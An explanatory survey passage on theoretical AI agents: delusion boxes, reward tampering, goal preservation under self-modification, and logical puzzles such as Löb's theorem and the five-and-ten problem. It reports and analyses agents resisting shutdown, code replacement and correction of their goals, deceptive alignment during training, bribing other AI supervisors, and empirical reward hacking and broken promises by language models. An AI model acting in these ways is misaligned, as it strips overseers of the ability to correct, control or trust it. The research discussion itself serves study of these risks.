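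Ring and Orseau use this model to define a survival agent, whose utility is 1 whenever its code matches the original and 0 otherwise. Such an agent benefits from learning about dangers, but in some worlds it stops exploring. Suppose pressing button 0 deletes the agent's code for one step and then restores it. Once the agent considers this likely enough, it never presses button 0 again. If the button later becomes harmless, or even necessary for survival, the agent will not find out.

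An ideal reward-seeker with a delusion box behaves exactly like the survival agent under two special assumptions. The first is that only one other program can replace its code. Ring and Orseau call this program the "simpleton", which always takes the same action and sets the box to give a reward of 0. The second is that the reward-seeker can still read its true reward elsewhere in its percepts, so it loses no information by using the box. The box then gives a reward of 1 while the original code is intact and 0 once the simpleton replaces it, which matches the survival agent's utility function.

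The robot with an anvil over its computer cuts the rope only when the expected gain in reward outweighs the expected loss. With a working box, it already receives the maximum reward and has nothing to gain, so it leaves the rope alone if there is any chance that cutting it would stop the reward. The box therefore makes the robot less reckless than one that receives little reward, but it also gives the robot a reason to keep out engineers who want to disconnect the box or replace the robot's code.

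The argument depends heavily on the replacement program being a simpleton. If the replacement also set the box to give a reward of 1, the reward-seeker would not care which program ran, but the survival agent would still resist. The argument concerns agents that already know their environment, though Ring and Orseau think it reasonable to assume that learning agents end up behaving the same way.

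The other agents face harder choices. The goal-seeker may first look for a safe place to use the box, which could mean hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. Or it may pursue its goal in the real world if that is safe enough. The prediction-seeker also wants to survive, because a simpleton that let the real world through would make many prediction errors. But it has to look at the world to notice threats, and looking causes errors too. The knowledge-seeker needs intact code to keep choosing well, but staying intact teaches it nothing new, so it does not turn into a survival agent.

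### How a learner comes to care about the camera

Ring and Orseau assume that the agent finds out about the box. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that the evidence itself would draw a capable learner towards controlling its sensors, because the learner can never separate the message that something is good from what the message describes.

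In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument with a magic box that displays a number from 0 to 1 for how good the world is. A camera films the display, and a computer passes the number to an agent as its reward. The agent can explain its past rewards with two models. In the distal model, reward equals the number on the display, and in the proximal model, it equals the number the camera records. Both models fit the past perfectly if nothing has ever come between the display and the camera.

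The agent can test the distal and proximal models by holding a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the display shows 0.6, the distal model predicts a reward of 0.6 and the proximal model predicts 1. The reward arrives through the camera, so the agent receives 1 and drops the distal model. Its designers wanted it to believe that model, but the model is wrong about where the reward comes from.

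Such a test can be worthwhile even if the agent doubts the proximal model. Suppose the agent gives up one step's reward of 0.6 to prepare the sheet, and 1,000 steps remain afterwards. If the proximal model is right, the agent gains an extra 0.4 per step, or 400 in all, so the test is worthwhile if the agent gives that model a probability above 0.15%. With only two steps remaining, the probability would have to exceed 75%. Cohen and his co-authors therefore discuss myopia, meaning concern for only the near future, as a possible remedy, though they have reservations about it.

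The argument depends on several assumptions:

- The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people would.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information. Cohen has deliberately designed an agent that violates this assumption.
- It does not start out regarding the distal model as vastly more plausible.
- Testing the two models is cheap.
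- An agent with enough ways to act could secure control of its reward against human resistance.

The assumption about plausibility fails for a chess program, because "winning brings reward" is a far simpler hypothesis than one that includes the Earth, a computer and the circuits that record a win. But an agent that works in the real world already has to understand computers and cameras, so the proximal model adds little complexity. One of the interviewers suggested holding a sheet of paper in front of the camera a few times during training and signalling to the agent that those rewards do not count. Cohen replied that if trainers sent that signal with a button, the proximal model would become only slightly more complex, because it could say that reward is what the camera sees as long as nobody presses the button. Enough such complications might make the agent dismiss the proximal model, and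 Cohen would like people to investigate that.

An agent that accepts the proximal model has a reason to protect the camera for as long as it can. If it can cut the risk of losing its reward over the next million years from one in a million to one in ten million, it will do so, even if that requires a defence against comets. It would then compete with people for the energy they need to grow food. In an article for The Decoder, the same researchers concluded that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with human survival.

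One interviewer objected that the agent could more easily change its own code or memory. Cohen answered that it would then expect someone to shut it down the next day, so it would have to take control of its surroundings anyway. He also doubts that other advanced agents could supervise it, since the agent could offer them maximum reward forever in return for not interfering.

### Whether trained systems want reward

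AIXI maximises reward by definition, but trained systems may not. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner (TurnTrout) argues that reward mainly changes which thoughts and actions become more likely. His essay covers model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network to repeat actions that led to high reward, without giving it a model of the world to plan with.

In one of Turner's examples, a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever the robot was computing at the time, which probably concerned rubbish and bins. Later the robot learns that the button causes these changes. Its thoughts about the button have never been reinforced, so it has no particular reason to seize the button. If it cares about tidy rooms, it has a reason to stay away, because pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead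 of tidying.

Turner also rejects the argument that training must produce reward-seekers because it selects for high reward. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is always red, training selects equally for reaching goals and for reaching red objects. Evolution selected for passing on genes, yet most people do not make that their main aim. Cohen replies that evolution is slow and crude, and that better algorithms will much more quickly discard policies that fall short of maximum reward.

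Much of their disagreement concerns the plausibility assumption. In Cohen's terms, Turner's robot has an enormous bias towards the distal model, and Cohen accepts that narrow training can produce such a bias. But he thinks a general agent in a new situation must often learn what it should achieve from some observation, such as the score in an unfamiliar video game, and it can interfere with that observation. Turner's argument seems stronger for systems that act on trained habits, and Cohen's for systems that work out their goals as they go. According to the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern took a broader view than Turner, arguing that reward is the target for many reinforcement learning algorithms.

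In a later essay, Turner withdrew an argument that assumed systems would not know about reward early in training. Language models learn about reward from text before their reinforcement learning begins, so that training can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that standard training will not produce it spontaneously. He also distinguishes tampering with the reward signal from finding unintended ways to score well, such as hard-coding the answers to a test. In a 2024 experiment by Anthropic, models rewrote their own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that the models had first trained on a series of increasingly gameable tasks, which may not happen naturally, but that further training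 did not eliminate the behaviour.

Africa and Ting ran the experiment closest to the delusion box. They trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to complete tasks and then grade their own work. When the grade was the reward, Llama's reward for summarising news articles rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. With an external reward and no self-grading, accuracy was about 0.20. Grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they determined the reward and by 0.55 when they had no effect on it, so much of the gap was ordinary overconfidence. The result resembles what Ring and Orseau predicted, but it does not show that the models wanted reward, because training would reinforce high grades as Turner describes. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested larger models, without further training, in a text game where the player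 should water tomatoes but can instead make them all look watered. GPT-5-mini averaged an apparent score of 13.26 and a true score of 3.41. But the prompts did not state the goal, so the model may not have known that it was cheating.

Models also exploit the way they are scored on ordinary tasks. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 did so in every run of one task. o3 did this over 43 times as often on a set of tasks where it could see the whole scoring function as on another set, though the tasks also differed in other ways. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow reward itself in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They used versions of o3 that had no safety training and came from different stages of reinforcement learning. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which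 the automatic grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed for its task. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it believed would earn reward, but this does not contradict Turner's prediction, because none of the models had to tamper with the grader.

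## An agent that can rewrite its own utility function

A robot that holds a photograph in front of its camera changes the input to its utility function but not the function itself. If the function is a file in the robot's memory, the robot could also replace it with one that gives every history the highest possible score, and it would then have nothing left to achieve.

Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that almost all advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification. An agent considering a new goal can judge the change only by its present goal. A robot that wants sorted screws can foresee that it would sort fewer of them if it wanted something else, so it would judge the change to be bad.

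A change of goal does more damage than most mistakes because it affects every later action. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books until an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. From then on, it works against what it used to want. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he describes a chess robot that resists being made to play draughts as well, because it would then play less chess.

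Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls this motive goal-content integrity. It applies only to final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, so the robot should give up the subgoal of fetching a magnet when it learns that the screws are brass. Bostrom thinks that for software this motive is in a sense more basic than survival, since a program that can copy itself loses little if one copy disappears while others with the same goal remain.

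Omohundro and Bostrom both assume that the agent foresees how it will behave after the change and judges that behaviour by its current goal, but an agent can fail to do either.

### Three ways to value the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalise the argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. Each action in their model has one part that is an ordinary action in the world, such as picking up a screw, and another that determines what the agent will be like at the next step.

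In one version of the model, the second part of each action names the agent's next policy. It has to be a name, such as the text of a program, because there are always more policies than actions. In the other version, the second part is the agent's next utility function, and the agent then follows a policy that is optimal under that function. An agent that chooses its current policy or utility function again has not modified itself.

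The model deliberately exaggerates the agent's powers. The agent can make any modification at any time and knows what each one will do. Everitt and colleagues also count accidents as self-modification, such as when a Mars rover damages its computer by driving into a rock.

They define three ways to value an action a after a history h:

$$\begin{aligned}
Q^{\text{he}}(ha)&=\mathbb{E}\big[u_{t+1}(h')+\gamma V^{\text{he},\pi}(h')\big]\\
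Q^{\text{ig}}_t(ha)&=\mathbb{E}\big[u_t(h')+\gamma V^{\text{ig},\pi}_t(h')\big]\\
Q^{\text{re}}_t(ha)&=\mathbb{E}\big[u_t(h')+\gamma V^{\text{re},\pi_{t+1}}_t(h')\big]
\end{aligned}$$

Here h′ is the history with the new action and percept added, and γ is the discount factor. The present utility function and policy are $u_t$ and π, and the action installs $u_{t+1}$ and $\pi_{t+1}$. V is the value of everything that follows, calculated by the same rule.

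The first line describes a hedonistic agent, which scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then. The second describes an ignorant agent, which uses its present function and assumes it will always follow its present policy. The third describes a realistic agent, which also uses its present function but works out what its modified self would do.

Suppose a robot has ten steps left and sorting screws is worth 0.6 per step by its present goal. Before it starts, it can switch to a utility function that is always 1. After the switch it would sit still, which is worth nothing by its present goal. The table leaves out discounting.

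| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of switching | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 0 | Keeps the goal |

Everitt and colleagues prove that switching its utility function to a constant 1 is optimal for a hedonistic agent in any environment. This remains true if the agent foresees how its behaviour will change. After the switch, it may be indifferent to being shut down, or it may act only to stay in operation and keep receiving maximum utility, much like the survival agent.

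The ignorant agent predicts 6 units whether or not it switches goals, because it expects to go on sorting screws either way. If it switches, it gets 0. Because it is indifferent to the change, a bonus of 0.01 would be enough to make it switch. Everitt and colleagues note that agents with a dualistic view of the world are typically ignorant in this sense. AIXI makes the same mistake when it accepts 6 units for a memory wipe.

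The realistic rule is essentially the one Ring and Orseau used for agents whose code the world can rewrite. It also helps an agent that cannot prevent a change. A commenter on Heinisch's essay describes a game in which an agent makes two moves, sending A or B each time. Under its first utility function, AA is worth 10, AB −1, BA 0 and BB 1. Between the two moves, a program swaps the values of AA and AB. An ignorant agent starts with A, expecting 10. Its later self then prefers AB and sends B, so the result is worth −1 under the first function. A realistic agent foresees this and starts with B. Its later self sends B again, for a result worth 1. Another commenter compared such an agent to a group of players, one for each utility function it might have, playing a game against one another.

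### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem concerns a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy $\pi_1$ and a utility function $u_1$. Whatever policy $\pi_t$ it has rewritten itself into by step t, its next action is as good by the original standard as the one its first policy would have chosen:

$$Q^{\text{re}}_1\big(h\,\pi_t(h)\big)=Q^{\text{re}}_1\big(h\,\pi_1(h)\big)$$

The agent may still modify itself, for example by installing a faster program that behaves identically. But it will not install a program that does worse after even one percept it might receive. Suppose a screw-sorting robot considers a new program that sorts perfectly unless it sees a purple screw, and then stops for good. If the robot gives purple screws a probability of one in a million, the new program is worth slightly less than the old one, so an exact maximiser rejects it. The proof repeats this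 comparison at every step, which works because the agent gives every possible percept a nonzero probability.

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already proved that, under some usual assumptions, an agent able to modify itself would not change its utility function. Everitt and colleagues point out that this shows only that some optimal policy makes no modifications. Even the ignorant agent has such a policy, because it values keeping and changing its goal equally and can choose to keep it. Everitt and colleagues' theorem covers every optimal policy, so it does not depend on how the agent breaks ties.

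The guarantee covers only on-policy histories. Suppose the robot installs a program that sorts screws as before, but smashes its camera if the history shows that the robot has thrown a tray on the floor. The robot would never choose to throw a tray, so the extra instruction does not reduce its expected utility, and the theorem does not rule it out. The model never produces this history, but in a real workshop a short circuit could jerk the arm and throw the tray, and the robot would then smash its camera.

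The theorem also does not rule out the delusion box. In one of the paper's examples, an agent plays chess through a text interface and is rewarded for winning. A bug lets it submit a command that sets its utility function to a constant 1. A realistic agent refuses, because it would then win fewer games. But Everitt and colleagues note that their result does not rule out the agent reprogramming the chessboard to report wins, since that changes its percepts and not its utility function.

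A stable goal can also be a problem for the designers. If they wrote the first utility function badly and want to correct it, a realistic agent will resist. If they planned to update the function as the agent learned what people want, the agent has a reason to modify itself so that it stops learning. It may also remove an exploration rule that lowers its expected utility.

A simulation in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) shows similar behaviour in a toy universe where an agent makes cars. The agent avoids creating a successor with a different reward function if the difference would lead to actions that are worse by the original function. It accepts differences that do not affect behaviour. It also has an incentive to block any physical process that could corrupt its reward function.

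### Small errors that grow

The theorem requires perfect optimisation. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, consider an agent whose choices can fall short of the best by up to ε. In the worst case, its expected loss after t steps of possible self-modification is

$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

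up to a constant factor. With γ = 0.9 and utilities between 0 and 1 per step, the most that an agent can expect from any point onwards is 10. At ε = 0.01, the formula reaches 10 at step 67.

The loss grows because of discounting. Suppose the agent considers a program that works perfectly for 66 steps and achieves nothing from then on. The agent would eventually lose 10 units, but discounted to today, that loss is 10 × 0.9^66, just under 0.01. An agent that tolerates errors of 0.01 may therefore install the program. Without self-modification, the agent would choose again at step 67 and could again lose only about 0.01.

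Errors in the agent's knowledge do not grow in this way. If its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 per step, its worst-case loss is about 0.2, however long it runs. The agent still makes the best choice according to its slightly wrong utility function, so it never installs a successor that does worse by that function. Tětek and colleagues stress that these are worst cases and that an actual agent may do better. They also assume that the agent can rewrite itself freely and that nobody can correct it.

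Real agents make both kinds of error, and the two together can still cause an exponential loss of value. Everitt and colleagues' theorem is therefore a poor guide to a machine that is only nearly rational, particularly if it discounts the future heavily.

### When the world can read the agent's code

Everitt and colleagues assume that an agent's modifications have no direct effect on its percepts. Orseau and Ring had earlier explored the opposite case in *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* (2011), the companion to their paper on the delusion box. In their model, the agent can modify its own code, and the environment can read the code but not change it. The environment can therefore treat an agent differently depending on its code.

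The environment cannot overwrite such an agent, but Ring and Orseau explain that the agent can change its own code so that it no longer optimises its utility function. They call an agent mortal if this can happen to it.

Their test case is the Simpleton Gambit, which Heinisch describes as a Faustian deal. The agent can have the maximum utility from now on if it turns itself into a simpleton, which always takes the same action. For example, a robot that earns a reward of 0.6 per step for sorting screws could instead receive 1 per step for doing nothing useful. Over ten steps, it would earn 10 by accepting the offer, compared with 6 for sorting screws.

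A realistic agent whose utility is its reward accepts this offer. It correctly foresees that it will become a simpleton, but its present utility function counts only rewards, and the simpleton will receive more of them. A realistic agent whose utility is the number of sorted screws refuses, because the simpleton will sort none. Goal preservation protects what the utility function measures, which may not include the agent's intelligence or its designers' purpose.

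Heinisch analyses a version in which the deal changes the agent's utility function. He initially favours an agent that adds up the utility it will experience at each step, much like the hedonistic agent. In the discussion, Heinisch agreed that this agent would probably accept the deal, depending on how many steps remained and how bad the change looked under its current utility function. A commenter proposed a realistic agent instead and pointed out that it would refuse.

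LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* adds that an agent may be mistaken about the offer. If the promised reward never comes, a simpleton can do nothing about it. Suppose the reward-seeking robot believes the offer is genuine with probability p and expects no reward otherwise. It accepts whenever p is above 0.6, so it may take a nearly 40% risk of losing everything.

### Changing a goal to influence others

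An agent may also have ordinary strategic reasons to change its goal. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a game in which an agent promises to reward a person called Alice if she treats it well.

Suppose Alice can repair the robot's arm. The robot expects to sort screws worth 10 units with a working arm, but only 2 without one. It promises to do 3 units' worth of work on Alice's bench in return for the repair. But once she has repaired the arm, the robot would get 10 units by breaking the promise and only 7 by keeping it. Alice foresees that it would break the promise, so she doesn't repair the arm, and the robot gets only 2 units.

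The robot can do better by adding a penalty of 5 for broken promises to its utility function and letting Alice inspect the result. Breaking the promise is then worth 5 and keeping it is worth 7, so Alice repairs the arm, and the robot ends up with 7 units by its original function. A threat can work the same way. Omohundro, who credits the idea to Carl Shulman, imagines an agent that gives itself a desire for revenge, even when revenge would leave it worse off, and shows its new preferences to a possible attacker.

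According to Miller and colleagues, three conditions must usually hold for an agent to change its own utility function. The agent must expect the change to lead to better outcomes as judged by its current utility function, it must care how others treat it, and others must be able to see at least part of its utility function. An agent that quickly becomes far more powerful than everyone else does not care how others treat it, so it would probably keep its utility function.

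The third condition may be hard to meet, because Alice has to believe that the new penalty is real and that no hidden program will later remove it. The ability to change goals also weakens reputation as the usual reason for trusting an agent. An agent that can cheat Alice and then visibly reform itself for its next partner loses less from a bad reputation.

Other agents may also care what a system's goal is. Omohundro suggests that a very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and that a defeated military system would prefer a partial change of goals to destruction. Miller and colleagues imagine a machine that at first wants only paperclips. It gives its programmers' wishes equal weight alongside paperclips, then adds human flourishing as a third equal part. Much later, in fierce competition with thousands of similar machines, it gives paperclips only a small percentage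 of the weight.

In these cases the agent still judges the change by its present function and foresees the results, as Omohundro's argument requires. But the argument also assumes that the world responds in the same way whatever the agent's goal is. That assumption fails here, so an agent following the realistic rule chooses to change its function. A long series of changes can then lead far from the original function, because the agent judges each change by the function it adopted in the previous one.

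### Utility functions that refer to themselves

Everitt and colleagues also assume that utility depends only on percepts and actions in the world, not on the modifications themselves. Omohundro's counterexample is an agent whose utility is the total future time for which its stored utility function is zero. This agent does best by overwriting the stored function with zero. If the robot had this goal and ten steps left, keeping its function might be worth 0 and overwriting it would be worth 10.

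Omohundro considers this example obscure, but Bostrom gives a more familiar one, in which an agent has the final goal of becoming motivated by compassion. This is a preference about preferences, and an agent that has it may change its other goals without acting against its present ones.

A designer could use the same feature to forbid self-modification, by making the utility function punish it. Everitt and colleagues avoid this because some modifications are useful, and it may be hard to allow only those. Omohundro doubts such a ban would work, because the agent would treat it as an obstacle. It could build a separate machine to do the forbidden computation, or run modified software on top of its original code.

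Storage is another exception, since a utility function takes up memory. Suppose one clause applies only to left-handed screws, and storing it reduces the robot's utility by 0.001 units per step. If the clause improves a decision by 0.5 units once in a thousand steps, it adds an average of only 0.0005 units per step, so the robot should delete it. Miller and colleagues mention an agent that wants one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. Once the agent has a proof, it can drop the half that no longer applies, but its only reason to do so is to save memory.

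### Systems with no explicit utility function

The theorem assumes that the agent has a utility function that its actions can replace. In a neural network that has learned by trial and error, a large set of numerical weights together determine what it does, and the network need not contain such a function.

Omohundro expected that such systems would eventually write their goals down. Designers may leave a goal implicit in a complicated algorithm, but a system that can predict the effects of its actions will predict that its future versions will also have reason to modify themselves. To ensure that those modifications serve its present goal, it should state that goal clearly. Omohundro also argues that a system with inconsistent preferences wastes resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could keep driving between the three cities for ever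 without ending up better off.

This reasoning applies to a system that already cares about future results, but it doesn't settle whether training produces such a system. Finding a utility function that fits a system's behaviour does not show that the system cares about future results, and it is no evidence that the system would protect that function. Everitt and colleagues observe that, if self-modification is impossible, every policy is optimal for some utility function, such as one that assigns maximum utility whenever the latest action agrees with the policy. Such a function exists even for a robot that would hold still while engineers replaced its software.

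But a system can protect a goal that nobody has written down. To stay away from the reward button, Turner's tidy robot needs only a preference about the future and a correct prediction of what training would do to it.

The incentive to avoid modification also depends on how far ahead a system's preferences reach. A system that cares only about its current task loses nothing if its trainers change its weights afterwards. *Institutional AI* (2026) therefore attributes the incentive to trained systems whose objectives extend beyond the next change to their weights. Such a system might work out what its trainers reward and do that during training to avoid being modified, which researchers call deceptive alignment. In the earlier example, a robot that gave up one step of its own goal to satisfy its trainers would lose 0.6 units and could save the 6 units it expected from the next ten steps.

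People don't guard their goals as strictly as the argument predicts. Bostrom observes that we often seem happy to let our final values drift, perhaps because we don't know exactly what they are. Someone who is unsure what to want has a reason to stay open to correction, but the realistic agent doesn't, because its model includes uncertainty about the world and none about its own utility function.

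## Agents that prove theorems about their own choices and successors

Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent knows in advance what a changed version of itself would do. A real agent would have to find out, and it can't simply simulate the new version if that version is supposed to be cleverer. It could instead study the new version's program and prove theorems about it. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, think that self-improving systems will probably use some form of logic whenever they need high confidence in what a future version will do. This causes problems when the program under study is the one searching for the proof, or one that reasons in the same way.

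### Löb's theorem

Let □P stand for "P is provable" in some formal system, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Anyone who trusts the system will accept that if it proves P, then P is true. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that the system itself can prove this only for sentences that it can prove anyway. In symbols,

$$\Box(\Box P\to P)\to\Box P$$

If it is provable that a proof of P would imply the truth of P, then P is provable.

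Löb's theorem follows quickly from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose a system proves □P → P, and add the assumption that P is false. The enlarged system can then prove that the original system does not prove P, which amounts to proving its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged system is therefore inconsistent. Since assuming that P is false leads to a contradiction, the original system proves P. Gödel's theorem also follows from Löb's, as *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes, because it is the special case in which P is a contradiction.

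Löb's theorem can help programs cooperate. FairBot is a program that plays a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and can read its opponent's program. It cooperates if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. To see why, let P be the sentence "both cooperate". If P were provable, each program would find the proof and cooperate, so P would be true. Löb's theorem then implies that P is provable, so both cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues have since checked this kind of argument by computer.

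Löb's theorem puts no limit on the length of a proof, but a real program has to stop searching at some point. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses a bounded version of the theorem from work by Andrew Critch. Roughly, if a system can verify that finding a proof of a hypothesis within a length limit would make the hypothesis true, then a search within that limit will find a proof, provided the limit is large enough.

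### The five-and-ten problem

The same kind of self-fulfilling proof can make an agent choose badly. In one example, an agent that cares only about money chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. In Demski and Garrabrant's version, the agent A and the universe U are short programs, and each can refer to the other's text.

- U returns 10 if A returns 10, and 5 if A returns 5.
- A spends a long time looking for proofs of sentences of the form "if A returns 5 then U returns x, and if A returns 10 then U returns y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it returns 5. Otherwise it returns 10.

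One would expect A to find no such proof and take the 10. But let P be the sentence "if A returns 5 then U returns 5, and if A returns 10 then U returns 0". The agent can reason as follows:

1. Suppose P is provable.
2. Then A's search finds the proof. Since 5 is greater than 0, A returns 5.
3. U therefore returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. A does not return 10. Logic counts an "if" sentence as true whenever its "if" part is false, so the second half of P is true too.
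5. So if P is provable, P is true.

Every step uses only the text of the two programs, so A's proof system can prove the conclusion. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove P itself. If A searches long enough, it finds the proof and takes the five dollars.

P is true, and the agent has made no logical error. The agent can also prove, directly from U's program, that taking the 10 yields 10. The two results are compatible because the agent never takes the 10. Demski and Garrabrant call proofs like the one for P spurious. Thinking for longer doesn't help, because a long search is what lets the agent find the spurious proof.

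The failure is partly due to the agent's design, since A takes the 10 only by default. An agent could instead search the shortest proofs first and act on the first one that compares all its options. In this universe that agent takes the 10, because the genuine proof is very short. But in a universe that behaves the same way and is only harder to predict, the genuine proof is longer while the spurious one is hardly any longer, so the agent finds the spurious one first.

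An agent that uses conditional probabilities has a related difficulty. If it is certain that it won't take the 10, the probability of any result given that it takes the 10 is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. AIXI avoids this because its actions are inputs to its hypotheses, which leave out AIXI itself.

People have no trouble taking ten dollars over five. Someone who knows they will take the ten may believe something absurd about taking the five, for example that they would do it only if they had gone blind. This belief is harmless because it concerns an option they would reject anyway. The agent's absurd belief is about the ten, the better option, so it keeps the agent from taking the ten and discovering that the belief is false.

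### Acting against a proof

One repair makes the agent take any action it proves it will not take. Before comparing payoffs, the agent looks for a proof that it will not take the 10, and if it finds one, it takes the 10 immediately. It does the same for the 5. Researchers call this the chicken rule, because the agent plays chicken with the universe.

If the proof system proves only true sentences, the agent never finds a proof that it won't take some action, since it would then take that action and make the proven sentence false. This also rules out the spurious proof of P. P implies that taking the 10 yields 0, while U's program implies that it yields 10, so together they imply that the agent does not take the 10. If P were provable, "A does not return 10" would therefore be provable too, and the agent would make it false by returning 10.

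In the comments on *Decision Theory* (abramdemski and Garrabrant, 2018), Garrabrant points out that this defence was developed for a system that also proves everything that follows from what it proves. A limited search may miss the proof of "I take the 5" and still find a proof of "I take the 5 and 1 + 1 = 2". The rule does not apply to the longer sentence, so the agent can use that sentence to complete the spurious argument. The rule also prevents the agent from proving what it is about to do, which is awkward if its plans depend on knowing its next action.

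One commenter, Shmi, saw no need for any of this. Shmi argued that an agent can stop once it examines its program and finds that it takes the 10, because anything that took the 5 would be a different agent. Vladimir Nesov replied that an agent that uses such an analysis to decide needs a response to every answer the analysis might give, including "you take the 5". If the agent responds to that answer by taking the 10, the answer never comes up in reality. Nesov seems to be right, because Shmi's agent has no way to correct a bad answer.

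### Exploration and small uncertainties

Another common suggestion, that a real agent is never certain what it will do because its hardware might fail, doesn't solve the problem. If the agent is 95% sure that it faces the five-and-ten problem, it can still construct the spurious proof within that 95%. Uncertainty also doesn't make its expectations sensible. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to end badly because it would then be insane, so it keeps going left.

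It helps more if the agent occasionally takes each action at random, a strategy called epsilon-exploration. It then eventually takes the ten dollars and sees what happens. The agent must be unable to predict when it will explore. Otherwise it can treat those occasions as a separate case and learn nothing from them about ordinary ones.

Exploration is risky when some actions are irreversible. Suppose a robot picks one of ten actions at random on 1% of its steps, and one of the ten switches it off for good. After 1,000 steps, the chance that it is still running is about 37%. Garrabrant suggests that an agent could explore extremely rarely and learn from simulations of worlds in which it did explore. But this works only if nothing else in the environment learns from those simulated worlds, which is a strange assumption about an agent that is part of its environment.

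An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from exploration. Suppose it applies for a job guarding valuables, and the interviewer can read its program. If the agent steals once at random, the interviewer may not foresee the theft or may not think a one-off worth punishing, so the agent learns that stealing benefits it. But if stealing were its regular policy, the interviewer would see that in the program and not hire it.

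The commenter Gurkenglas proposed giving every action an infinitely small probability, which keeps the calculation defined even though the agent never explores in practice. Garrabrant answered with a pair of twins who run the same program. Each chooses between 5 and 10, and both get nothing if their choices differ. An agent that ignores proofs about its own choice can still find a spurious proof that its twin takes the 5, which makes the 10 look worthless. It can also prove that the twins always match, which makes the 10 look better. If it falls back on the 5 whenever its proofs conflict, both twins take the 5, which completes the spurious proof. Gurkenglas replied that the twin's choice has the same tiny uncertainty, so the agent could prove only that a mismatch is very unlikely.

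### Defining "what would happen if"

The twins also show why it is hard to define counterfactuals, claims about what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. The most obvious method is to remove the agent from the world, insert the other choice and leave everything else unchanged. This solves the ordinary five-and-ten problem, but with twins it holds the other twin's choice fixed. If each expects the other to take the 5, taking the 10 seems to pay nothing, so both keep taking the 5.

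One could treat exact copies as under the agent's control, so that changing one choice changes both and the twins take the 10. Demski and Garrabrant note that control should presumably weaken for programs that are merely similar, but nobody knows exactly how. Most existing theories of counterfactuals don't help, because an agent that knows its own program has to consider a choice that is logically impossible.

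A different logic might disallow step 4, the inference that an "if" sentence is true because its "if" part is false. Relevance logics, which require the two parts of an "if" sentence to bear on each other, are a natural candidate. But blocking the spurious proof does not by itself give a correct account of what each choice would lead to.

We can easily see the right answer from outside the problem by inserting different agents and comparing how they do. But this comparison relies on our having already divided the world into an agent and its surroundings. Demski and Garrabrant consider that division most of the work of solving the problem, and the agent has to make it from inside the world.

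### Approving a successor

An agent that plans for the long term also has to trust choices it can't foresee. People plan their route through a new city and trust themselves to work out the individual steps on the way. Demski and Garrabrant call this kind of trust Vingean reflection. An agent that builds a more intelligent successor needs a great deal of this trust.

Fallenstein and Soares study an agent with a cautious fallback policy and a clever component, the suggester, that it doesn't fully trust. The suggester proposes an action together with a proof, in a formal theory T, of

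$$EU(o,a)\;\ge\;EU\big(o,\pi_{\text{fb}}(o)\big)$$

Here o is what the agent has observed, a is the proposed action, $\pi_{\text{fb}}$ is the fallback policy, and EU is expected utility. The agent takes the action if the proof is valid and otherwise follows the fallback policy. As long as T proves only true sentences, the agent never expects to do worse than its fallback.

Suppose a screw-sorting robot works like this, with standing still as its fallback, and is considering installing a faster successor of the same design. Fallenstein and Soares treat installing the successor as an ordinary action, in keeping with the idea of an agent embedded in space and time. They also allow for a chance that something, such as a falling anvil, stops the successor from ever observing and choosing normally, and they assign that case its own utility.

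The robot would like to justify the successor as its designers justified the robot. The successor will either stand still or do something that it has proved to be at least as good. So whatever it does will be at least as good as standing still. The last step requires the robot to prove that the successor's theory, T′, is reliable:

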